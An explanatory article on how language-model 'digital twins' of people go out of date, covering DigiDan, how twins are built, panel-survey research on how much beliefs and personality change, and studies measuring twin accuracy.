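# The static-snapshot problem: how a frozen language model can represent a person who keeps changing

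## What is frozen when a language model stands for a person?

A digital twin of a person is a language model set up to answer questions, or to act, as that person would. Its builder starts from a record of the person, such as books, text messages or an interview, and that record ends on some date. The person may later come to think or want something else. The static-snapshot problem is the gap that can result between twin and person. It raises two easily confused questions. One is whether the twin still predicts the person correctly. The other is whether a twin that reflects an earlier version of someone has any authority to act on that version's wishes.

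In an early case, a small group of researchers in the early 2020s trained the language model GPT-3 further on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings and named the result DigiDan. They asked Dennett and DigiDan whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. DigiDan's output was that some existing robots already have them, with the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT as the example. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". Twenty-five experts on Dennett then tried to pick his real answer out of five. Eleven chose this DigiDan answer and five chose Dennett's. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) thinks the experts had good reason to choose DigiDan's. For most of his career, Dennett was famous for holding that anything has beliefs if we can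 predict its behaviour well by ascribing beliefs to it, and he included chess machines. He became much more sceptical about AI only towards the end of his career.

It may be a little strong to say that Dennett changed his mind, because the two replies are partly about different machines. DigiDan's reply is about robots that move around in simple surroundings, while Dennett's is about "digital boxes" that do not act at all. Still, anyone who consulted DigiDan to learn what Dennett thought in the 2020s would have gotten his earlier view.

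DigiDan was an experiment, but by 2026 twins were a commercial product. Simile, a start-up that sells surveys of AI stand-ins for real consumers, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July, according to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. One of its clients, the pharmacy chain CVS Health, used 400,000 twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Other twins stand for one named person. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, built his from podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can try an idea on it before they bring it to him. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, reports on a mother who built a clone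 so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she travelled. She uploaded screenshots of her texts with him and documents on her values and the family rules. He asked the clone how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago.

An out-of-date twin does different damage in these settings. In a survey of 400,000 twins, many individual changes of mind can cancel out if they run in opposite directions, but not if the whole population has shifted the same way, as it might after a jump in prices. Allaire's employees get no such averaging, so if he has dropped a priority since the last upload, the twin will still give it to all of them.

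### How a twin is built

Every twin is built on a base model, a general-purpose language model. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) explains how such a model works. During training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to bring the prediction closer to the real token. In use, the model takes in a stretch of text, the context, and generates a reply one token at a time by sampling from the probabilities it has learned. In symbols, the reply is a draw from P(reply | context, W), where W stands for the weights. Normal use changes the context but not W, so information about a particular person can be added only by writing it into the context or by changing W.

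The usual way to make a language model stand for a person is to give it a persona prompt, a description of the person that it receives before any question. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls prompting the dominant method, because it needs no additional training. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study from Columbia Business School, the prompt was the only source of personal information for each twin. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026) puts the material on each participant at about 128,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 words, covering demographics, cognitive tests, financial decisions and personality measures. An interview can supply the material instead. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a reporter describes how an AI interviewer questioned her for nearly two hours on subjects from vaccines to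 policing, after which a language model processed her responses to create her double. The research team had used the same interviewer with more than 1,000 people.

Fine-tuning changes W by training the base model further on the person's messages, essays or transcripts, from which it learns their tone, style and preferences. DigiDan was built this way. Lin and colleagues note that fine-tuning can improve the likeness but takes a lot of computing and may damage the model's general abilities. Once the extra training ends, the weights are fixed again.

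Retrieval changes the context while the twin is in use and leaves W unchanged. The person's documents are stored in a searchable collection outside the model. When a question arrives, software finds the passages that seem relevant and copies them into the context, so the model can use them in its reply. Builders often combine retrieval with fine-tuning, using the documents for facts and the training for the person's manner.

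The weights are strictly frozen, but the rest of the twin stays frozen only if nobody updates it. An owner can rewrite a persona prompt in a minute, add a document every evening, or even replace the base model. In *The Copy and the Guru*, the technology writer Om Malik (2026) explains that he runs a bot on his own archive using open models from Kimi and Qwen, with OpenAI as a backup. Switching between these models could alter the bot's answers even if Malik's opinions had not changed. Answers can also change during a long conversation. Lin and colleagues cite findings that models with a prompted persona come to contradict their earlier statements and gradually drop the role. This drift in the model differs from staleness, which is error that arises because the person has changed since the snapshot, though the two may look alike from outside.

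### Three dates that can each be out of date

It follows that "how old is this twin?" has no single answer. At least three dates matter, and they can lie years apart.

The base model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing was added to its general training data, and it limits the knowledge of the world that the twin can draw on. If a twin is asked for its person's opinion of a law passed after the cutoff, it has to rely on whatever information the question or the retrieved documents supply. The cutoff also affects how the twin represents the person. Annoni and colleagues point out that the model may fall back on the base model's generic knowledge where the personal data have a gap. The less personal data the twin has, the more its opinions will be those that people in general expressed in writing before the cutoff.

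The personal data ends with the last book, message or interview that went into the twin. For a twin made from a single interview, it all comes from one afternoon. Most people mean this end date when they call a twin outdated. A newer base model doesn't change it, and can produce a twin with information about this year's events but a personality from some years ago.

The context, meaning the prompt, the stored notes and the document collection, is also frozen at its last edit. Reda Sadki's essay *Be careful, Karen* gives a small example. Sadki had built a double of Karen Watkins, the president of his foundation's board, and that evening he asked it a hard question about the foundation. Part of its reply, in Watkins's voice, was that a document was still waiting for her signature. The document had been signed four weeks earlier, and the signed copy was in the machine's own file system, but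 the double had drawn on a list of action points that nobody had updated. It gave a stale answer even though it was only a few hours old and the correct information was within its reach. The error was about a fact rather than Watkins's beliefs or wishes, though anybody would expect the real Watkins to get that fact right.

### A snapshot is often a blur

The word "snapshot" suggests a sharp picture of someone at one moment. It describes a two-hour interview fairly well but a lifetime's writing poorly, as DigiDan shows.

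*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports a test of a language model fine-tuned on 11 March 2022 on 15 books and 269 articles, most of Dennett's philosophical work. The researchers asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without discarding bad ones. Then 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, where guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51 percent of the time, far short of the 80 percent the researchers had predicted. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48 percent, and ordinary research participants were close to chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

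Those numbers measure how closely the model resembled Dennett, but not which stage of his career it resembled. One clue is that the model described a book Dennett had published in 2003 as forthcoming, so a model made in 2022 was producing text from the standpoint of about twenty years earlier. Schwitzgebel also observes that, on the robot question, Dennett's late scepticism made up a much smaller portion of his work than his earlier view did. He calls a digital replica "a snapshot -- or an average" of a person's output over time.

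Suppose an archive contains 90 passages in favour of a view and 10 passages, all recent, against it. Training pushes a model towards reproducing text in about those proportions. If a question gives no hint of the date, the model will give the old view about nine times in ten, and four separate answers will all give it about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), though in practice the wording of the question would shift these odds. Even if the archive ended yesterday, the model would still usually give the old view, because the person held it for longer. Strictly, this error is not staleness, since the data include the change of mind but contain far more passages supporting the old view.

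A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested giving recent writing more weight, or training with the date of each text attached. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that putting too much weight on too little text could produce strange or unstable results. Dennett wrote an enormous amount, but for most people the last two years of writing would provide very little to train on. An archive that spans decades is also useful, as long as nobody treats it as a single voice. Malik values his bot because it shows him how his thinking has evolved, and for much the same reason he will not let it represent him to others. He writes that a digital twin is "a monument to a self that stopped growing."

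### The argument that a mismatch is unavoidable

Annoni and colleagues state the problem in its most general form. People's beliefs, preferences and behaviour change, but a language model is static once trained, so they conclude that there is an "unavoidable mismatch" between the individual and the twin. They consider this a conceptual difficulty and also list two technical ones: gaps in the personal data and the tendency of models to state falsehoods with confidence.

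The argument is part of a larger case against the phrase "digital twin". That case starts with the kind of sameness the phrase implies, using an illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two white billiard balls have the same properties, but they are two separate balls. If one is painted red, it is still the same ball, but it no longer resembles the other. On this account, to call something a twin is to claim only resemblance. The illustration fits the snapshot problem because a person who changes is like the painted ball. They remain the same person but no longer resemble their twin.

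They then distinguish three readings of the metaphor, which differ in how closely the twin must resemble the person. On the behaviourist reading, the twin's outputs need only be close to what the person would plausibly say. The representational reading adds that the twin must have access to the memories, facts and experiences behind the person's identity, and must act coherently as one agent across work, friendship and family. The phenomenal reading also requires the twin to have experiences like the person's own, a condition they think current systems almost certainly do not meet. They place the argument from change under the behaviourist reading, the least demanding of the three, so it applies even to someone who only wants the twin to answer as the person would. The problem is worse on the representational reading, because a person gains new experiences every day.

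Annoni and colleagues say the ideal way to notice a mismatch is for the person to check whether the twin's outputs are things they could have said and would endorse. Where that is impossible, as it is for the dead, they propose that people who know the person well try to tell the twin from the original. They hold that DigiDan failed this test because experts and blog readers could "reliably" tell the difference, but that overstates the accuracy of the readers, who were wrong about half the time. A worse defect is that the judges rely on their own picture of the person, which may be as old as the twin's data. On the robot question, the experts' picture matched DigiDan and not Dennett. An outdated twin can pass if its judges are equally out of date, so the only safe comparison is with what the person says now.

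The premise that people keep changing is hard to dispute, but the premise that models stay fixed is less obviously true of twins than of weights. Annoni and colleagues describe retrieval from an outside collection of documents, and people can add to such a collection at any time. The mismatch is unavoidable only if nothing placed in the context can make up for weights formed earlier, and they do not argue for that claim. Even with fixed weights, a model's picture of the person need not be fixed if the model can work out how that person would respond to new events. The argument also gives no measure of how large the mismatch is, so a twin counts as mismatched whether it is wrong about its owner's favourite restaurant or about whether its owner wants surgery.

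They also ask which version of a person a model is "supposed to reflect". Better data could make a twin match its person as they are today, but it would not settle whether today's version is the one the model should reflect.

### What engineers mean by a digital twin

Engineers were the first to use the term "digital twin", and in their usage a frozen twin is close to a contradiction. Annoni and colleagues trace the idea to simulation work of the 1990s and to NASA, which in 2010 defined digital twins as simulations that mirror an air vehicle through its whole life. They say a digital twin needs both a virtual representation of a physical system and a continuous stream of data that reflects changes in that system as they happen. A car's dashboard display, fed by the car's sensors, therefore qualifies, while a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however exact its geometry.

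DigiDan was never a digital twin by that standard, because it could not incorporate anything Dennett wrote after its training data ended. Twins built from one interview fail it for the same reason. Some companies treat updating as a selling point. The polling firm YouGov (2026), for example, advertises its twins as based on a "continuously updated" understanding of real people.

A sensor in a turbine measures the quantity that engineers model, but what people type, post or tick on a survey captures only part of the person. Annoni and colleagues note that thoughts, emotions and intentions go unrecorded, and that people may behave differently when they know somebody is recording them. Someone may stop believing something months before the data show it. Fresh personal data also don't change the base model's training cutoff.

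### Telling change from noise

To judge whether a twin is out of date, one has to know how consistent the person's answers were to begin with. People sometimes answer the same question differently even when nothing about them has changed, because they misread it or waver between "agree" and "somewhat agree". Test-retest consistency measures how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. In HugAgent, a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere that tested language models as stand-ins for 54 people, the participants matched their own earlier answers 85.66 percent of the time after two weeks, according to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). The questions covered topics such as universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. Few people change their convictions on these in two weeks, so most of the 14 percent that didn't match is probably noise.

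Researchers often score a twin by dividing its agreement with the person by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers. If a person repeats 86 percent of their answers and the twin matches 77 percent, the twin scores 77/86, or about 0.90. Lin and colleagues seem to mean this sort of comparison when they write that twins built from interview transcripts can reproduce survey answers at near test-retest reliability.

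A twin can, however, agree with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves. If someone answers yes to a question nine times in ten, at random, two of their answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A twin that always answers yes will agree with them 90 percent of the time and so score above 1. A high score may mean only that the twin always gives the person's most common answer, without reproducing how their answers vary.

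The ratio also doesn't measure the effect of a twin's age, because a twin can be wrong from the day it is built. Measuring that effect requires comparing the same twin with the same person at two times. If a twin matches 75 percent of someone's answers in its first week and 70 percent a year later, and neither the model nor its context has changed, then staleness accounts for about five of the 30 points of error, and the other 25 were there from the start.

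## How much do people's beliefs and preferences change?

The five points of staleness in that example are hypothetical. The real figure depends on how much people change in a year, which is hard to separate from the noise in their answers. The best evidence comes from studies that ask the same people the same questions more than once, at intervals from a few minutes to several decades.

### Eight days of kidney choices

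In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the one available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had been on the waiting list and how much they drank before the diagnosis. Each session had 60 such choices and took about 22 minutes. Participants could do up to five sessions, on average 45 hours apart. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

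The researchers showed participants six of the cases twice in every session, shuffling the order of the facts and the positions of the patients so that nobody would recognise them. They then calculated response stability, the share of times a person made their more frequent choice in a given case. Someone who sees a case ten times and picks patient A eight times scores 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. Depending on the case, participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time, a range that includes the 14 percent in the HugAgent study. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more mixed.

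The other measure, model stability, shows how consistent a person's way of deciding is between sessions. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the person's 60 choices to estimate how much each fact counted for them. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often both chose the same patient. Model stability is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two models agree on 85 percent of pairs and would agree on 50 percent by chance, the score is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. Scores tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

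Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure. This put 147 people in the stable half on both measures, 153 in the unstable half on both, and 104 in the stable half on one and the unstable half on the other. A small neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was only 5 points for the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices, but this model made more errors in every group.

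Much of this could be noise. People who waver are hard to predict even if their values haven't changed. Wavering also lowers model stability, because 60 inconsistent choices will produce a somewhat different model each time. The two measures correlated at 0.65, as one might expect if noise drove a good part of both. The doubly unstable group provides better evidence of real change. In that group, networks trained on one session made more errors the further ahead they predicted, whereas plain noise would have made them equally inaccurate at any distance. The trend was clear for three of the four sessions tested.

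Even then the cause is uncertain. Participants who gave steady answers came to rely on fewer of the eight facts in later sessions, which might be because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't settle it, and whether a twin should follow such a change depends on the reason for it. The five sessions spanned about 8.4 days, and nobody's participation ran much beyond two weeks. The study therefore gives a good idea of how noisy moral choices are but can't show how much people change in a year. Its participants were also laypeople judging invented patients, and a transplant doctor's choices might be steadier.

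### Separating noise from change with three interviews

Suppose that people's answers to a question in 2006 correlate at 0.60 with their answers in 2008. This could happen because the question produces noisy answers, even if nobody changed, or because many people changed, even if their answers were exact. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart with two interviews, but they can with a third in 2010, because noise lowers the correlation as much over two years as over four, while real change accumulates.

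The sociologist David Heise turned this idea into a method in 1969. Let R be the question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's true positions. Let s12 be the stability from the first interview to the second, which is the correlation between people's true positions at those two times, and let s23 be the stability from the second to the third. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* derives three equations for the observed correlations: r12 = R × s12, r23 = R × s23 and r13 = R × s12 × s23. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities and gives R = r12 × r23 / r13. Dividing the third by the second gives s12 = r13 / r23.

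Suppose r12 and r23 are both 0.60 and r13 is 0.54. Reliability is then 0.36/0.54, or 0.67, and stability is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. A third of the variation in answers is noise, and people's true positions hardly moved in two years. If r13 had been 0.60, stability would have been 1 and all the inconsistency would have been noise, while if it had been 0.36, reliability would have been 1 and all of it would have been change.

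*Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the method to the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Reliability averaged 0.88 for facts such as education and religion, 0.66 for attitudes and 0.52 for beliefs about race.

The method depends on assumptions that sometimes fail. It assumes that reliability is the same at every interview and that errors are unrelated, but Valera warns that people who repeat a test within days may look too consistent because they can remember their answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found that taking part can also change later answers to at least some questions. The method also assumes that the first answer is related to the third only through the second. For confidence in the executive branch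 of the federal government, Hout and Hastings got a reliability of 10, though reliability should not exceed 1. Since r12 and r23 can't exceed 1, r13 must have been 0.1 or lower, so answers given under George W. Bush in 2006 were almost unrelated to answers given under Barack Obama in 2010.

Correlations also miss change that everyone shares, because they measure where people stand relative to one another. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the stability correlation stays at 1 even though every twin is out of date.

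### Settled dispositions or constant updating?

Heise's method assumes that people carry each change forward, so a person's position in 2010 starts from their position in 2008. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether adults change this way. They call this the active updating model, in which today's answer is the last answer plus whatever the person has taken in since. Their alternative is the settled dispositions model, in which each adult has a fixed baseline, and a news story or a bad week can push an answer away from it, but the effect is gone by the next interview.

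The two models make different predictions about a third interview. If people update their views, the second answer is the best predictor of the third, and the first adds nothing. If their views are settled, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and the best prediction is their average. Kiley and Vaisey estimated the weight of the second answer relative to the first for 183 General Social Survey questions, using panels that interviewed people three times over four years. The weight should be 0.5 for settled people and approach 1 for people who update. Most of the weights fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions showed no evidence of updating.

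One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If all the switches had been temporary, about half of these people, 129, would have repeated their new answer at the third interview. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the people who changed for good. That looks like an undercount, because some of the 129 would also be lasting changers. If every lasting changer repeated the new answer and the other switchers split evenly, 37 people changed for good (37 + 220/2 = 147), or 1.6 percent of the sample. On either count, most of the 257 apparent changes of mind didn't last.

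Vaisey and Kiley estimate that on most of the survey questions, fewer than 1 percent of people make a lasting change in two years, and fewer than 5 percent do on any question. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalyses the same data with a different statistical method. It treats each question in each panel as a separate case. Of the 536 cases, 71 percent favoured settled dispositions and 16 percent favoured updating. People with settled dispositions may still change their answers, but those changes tend not to last.

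Four years may be too short to detect lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and fitted a model in which each person's views could drift at a constant rate. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that this model fit best for 297 of 428 questions, while a settled dispositions model fit best for 112 and an active updating model for none. But the drift was slow, about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a five-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of one point, that is a fourteenth of a point.

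Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, think the two camps never disagreed much. With enough people and enough years, some lasting change will show up on nearly any question, so they measured how much there was. Across 609 questions from surveys in five countries, lasting differences between people typically made up 55 to 70 percent of the variation in answers, short-term fluctuation and error 22 to 37 percent, and lasting change within people 3 to 8 percent. When they excluded fluctuation and error, lasting change within people accounted for a median of 9.4 percent of the remaining variation.

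That last figure helps explain why adults differ from one another, which is a sociologist's question. For a twin, the comparison between lasting change and fluctuation matters more, because a twin starts with a record of its person and may already have most of the lasting differences right. Fluctuation is several times larger than lasting change. If a twin was accurate when new but its answer to a survey question differs from its person's two years later, the most likely reason is that the person's answer fluctuated.

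The findings are also a reason not to discard older material merely because of its age. On most of these questions, what someone said four years ago predicts their present answer about as well as what they said two years ago, and the average of the two predicts it better than either alone. Still, an average over thousands of people can hide a few who change a great deal. Daniel Dennett's late scepticism about AI, which DigiDan failed to reflect, is the kind of change that would barely affect such figures.

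### Which views move fastest

People's views change fastest when the subject of those views changes. In Edelmann and colleagues' data, the questions on which individuals changed most tend to be about confidence in particular leaders or parties, satisfaction with life, and current finances. Religious identification, views on gender roles and support for civil liberties hardly changed. Kiley and Vaisey found clear lasting change in confidence in the executive branch only in the panel where the president changed between the first two interviews. Some of those people may have changed their answers without changing their values, because they were judging a different president by the same standards.

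Heavy public debate can also shift opinions. On each of the six questions about gay rights, some people updated their views between 2006 and 2014, when leading politicians were changing their own positions. Opinion on legalising marijuana also moved a lot in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger people replacing older ones in the population. A company that surveys thousands of twins could miss a shift like this even if every twin still matched its person, because the shift came from people who were never in its sample.

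Changes in behaviour tend to last longer than changes in private opinion, apparently because something outside the person sustains them. Someone who buys a gun remains a gun owner until they get rid of it, and a new churchgoer makes friends at church who give them a reason to keep going. Vaisey and Kiley found lasting change in all three panels for only three items: owning a gun, going to bars and reading a newspaper.

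How much people change depends somewhat on age and education. All signs of updating disappeared after age 30 on whether most people can be trusted and on whether respondents call themselves liberal or conservative. A few questions showed the opposite pattern, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about until it concerns them. Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change played a smaller part among college graduates than among other Americans on more than 80 percent of the General Social Survey questions. A twin of a 22-year-old may need attention sooner than a twin of a 55-year-old graduate, though not on every subject.

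We can't infer much about tastes from these findings. Kiley and Vaisey point out that their data don't cover things like musical styles. A twin that shops or books restaurants for someone relies far more on such tastes than on views about civil liberties.

### Personality

Researchers usually describe personality by five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. People can keep their rank on a trait while their level changes. For example, the most organised student in a class may still be the most organised of the group at 50, even if everyone in it has become more organised. A twin has to get both the rank and the level right.

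Adults' rank relative to one another on personality traits is fairly stable. In *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 studies to estimate the correlation between two measurements taken 6.7 years apart. It was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A later meta-analysis of newer studies with 178,503 participants, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), found little further increase in stability after 25. Over a single year, the correlation in a large German panel is above 0.9, according to the psychology blog Replication Index (2019). But three waves of data can't separate lasting traits from passing states, such as a gloomy year, according to the same post.

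Average levels of personality traits change slowly, but the changes add up. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight long-running panels with 166,971 participants from four countries to estimate how each trait changes with age on average. The news site Silicon Canals reports that, between the ages of 15 and 90, extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and openness by 0.54, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48. Traits moved by 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations a year. At that pace, a twin built five years ago would be off by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which few of its users would notice, although individuals can change much more than the average.

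### Do people know how much they will change?

In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to regard the present as the point where their development stops. Their six studies had more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. If they are right, an owner may not know when a twin is due for an update.

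In one of them, participants took a personality test as themselves. Some then took it again as they would have answered ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to answer ten years later. The psychologists compared people's predictions with the memories of people a decade older, for example what 20-year-olds expected of the next ten years with what 30-year-olds recalled of the last ten. The younger group consistently expected less change than the older group remembered. A second study, about the importance of ten basic values, found the same pattern, though the gap narrowed with age. The gap also appeared in a third study, about favourite foods, favourite music and best friends, which people should be able to remember more accurately than their old personality scores.

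Critics object that the studies compared people of different ages instead of following the same people for ten years, and that the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To address the second objection, the psychologists checked their personality results against change measured in an earlier sample, and concluded that at least part of the error was in the predictions.

A mathematical objection is harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman expects her extraversion score to move by one point in ten years but has no idea in which direction. Her best single forecast is no change, the midpoint of what she expects. Ten years later, she correctly reports that her score has moved by a point. A researcher who averages the size of the changes for people like her will find a predicted change of zero and a remembered change of one point, although none of them was mistaken. Yes-or-no questions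 have a similar flaw. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance of having a new favourite food should answer that it will stay the same, but if people who reason this way judge their chances correctly, about 40 percent of them will change.

The survey in Wright and colleagues' study avoids that problem because it asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between ages 15 and 90, not where they end up. Participants rated the five personality traits as changing less than nearly all the others, but in the panels the traits changed as much as life satisfaction, health or income, and often more. This supports the idea that people think personality is more fixed than it is. But the survey asked about people in general, and someone who misjudges how much the average person changes could still be right about their own change.

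An owner who says that a twin will still be accurate in five years may therefore be overconfident, or may not know which way they will change. Asking owners how likely they are to change their minds on each subject the twin handles would be more informative. The 2013 studies didn't collect such probabilities, so they can't show whether people would estimate them accurately.

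## How far does a twin fall behind the person it copies?

Researchers have often measured how accurate new twins are, and the results depend heavily on the questions asked. Evidence on older twins is much rarer. Three studies from 2026 are somewhat relevant, but none isolates the effect of a twin's age.

### How accurate is a new twin?

The best-known twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For each person, a language model read the interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and predicted the answers to 150 of the survey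 questions.

A 2026 revision of the study uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. The interview twins matched 69.4 percent of their person's answers, or 72.8 percent when the model also had the person's answers to other survey questions. The participants themselves repeated 79.5 percent of their answers after two weeks. A twin's normalised accuracy is its accuracy divided by that 79.5 percent, which gives 0.87 for the interview twins (69.4/79.5) and 0.92 for the twins with both sources.

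Those scores look close to perfect partly because many of the answers are easy to guess. Always choosing the sample's most common answer to each question would be right 59.3 percent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.75. A better measure is how much of the gap between 59.3 and 79.5 percent a twin closes. The interview twins close half of it (10.1 of 20.2 points), and the twins with both sources close about two thirds (13.5 of 20.2). Twins given only a person's demographics scored 60.4 percent, 1.1 points better than guessing the most common answer.

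The twins also had to infer most of what they got right. On average, the interview stated the answer to about a tenth of the questions and stated or implied it for 41 percent, but for only 26 percent of those about political attitudes and votes. In the economic games, where no transcript revealed how a person would play, the extra information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with both sources missed their person's choice by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample mean.

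Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a start-up that sells surveys of AI stand-ins. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the study afterwards.

Other teams can't freely inspect those interviews, so much of the independent work uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions over several survey waves. Its creators held back the answers to 17 tasks, mostly experiments on biases in judgment plus a pricing study, and had twins predict them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins were 71.7 percent accurate, which is 87.7 percent of the participants' own consistency in repeating their answers. We can't compare these numbers directly with those for the interview twins, because accuracy here gives credit for near misses. If a person answers 5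 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test, comparing them with 1,784 of the original participants who returned for 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins, which were given hundreds of each person's earlier answers, had an average accuracy of 0.748 on the same near-miss scale. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference small enough to be chance. The base model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

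Giving twins more than demographics raised their average correlation with the people they copy a little, from 0.145 to 0.197. This correlation measures whether people who score high on an outcome also have twins who score high. Squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so on a typical outcome the twins' answers account for around 4 percent of the variation between people. Twins can be accurate and still correlate weakly with people because many people answer near the middle of a scale, so a twin that stays near the middle is usually close. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

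The interview twins may have done so much better partly because they used a newer model, but the Columbia team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on their own outcomes, with modest results at best. The choice of questions probably matters more. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household panel and tested them on 183 other questions from the panel. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the Columbia figure. A twin seems to do well when a new question resembles something already in its data, and much worse when the topic is unfamiliar, such as a new hiring algorithm.

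A weak correlation matters less to someone who only wants to know about a population. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly reassigning the twins' answers among the people would leave the average and the spread unchanged but remove all information about individuals. When they reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with Twin-2K-500, they found that twins could reproduce average human effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. Anyone testing whether twins go out of date therefore has to specify whether they are measuring accuracy about the population or about individuals.

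### What a two-week benchmark cannot show

Park and colleagues scored the interview twins against survey answers that participants gave in the same wave as the interview, so the twins had no time to go out of date. They used the second round, two weeks later, mainly to measure how consistent people are, though they also checked that scoring the twins against those later answers left the ranking of the different kinds of twin unchanged. They say that few attitudes should change in two weeks, and they chose the interval as a benchmark for noise. The normalised accuracy of 0.92 therefore doesn't measure how well a twin will predict the same person a year later.

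Lengthening the retest interval can hide a twin's ageing, because the score divides the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, and both can fall as the person changes. Suppose a new twin matches 73 percent of a person's answers and the person repeats 80 percent of them after two weeks, for a score of 73/80, or 0.91. Three years later, the same twin matches 66 percent of the person's current answers, and the person repeats 72 percent of their original answers, so the score is 66/72, or 0.92. The score has risen slightly, even though the twin now gets seven more answers in every hundred wrong. To detect ageing, researchers need the twin's raw accuracy at both dates, along with a short retest at each date to show how much of the error is noise.

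### Earlier answers, later questions

The closest study to this question is *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It used LISS, a panel of Dutch households that surveys the same people year after year. The researchers built twins from answers people gave before 2023 and tested them on answers the same people gave in 2023 and 2024. They ran two tests with 500 people each. In one, twins built from the panel's recurring surveys on subjects like health, work and politics predicted answers to one-off surveys. In the other, twins built from the one-off surveys predicted answers to the recurring ones.

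The study's results for individuals and populations are quite different. On the recurring surveys, GPT-5.4 with no personal information exactly matched 47.8 percent of people's answers. Adding background facts such as age, income and household raised this to 50.7 percent. A summary of the person's earlier answers, plus the most relevant of those answers word for word, raised it to 53.1 percent. The best result with any model was 53.6 percent. So the survey history added only two or three percentage points beyond the background facts.

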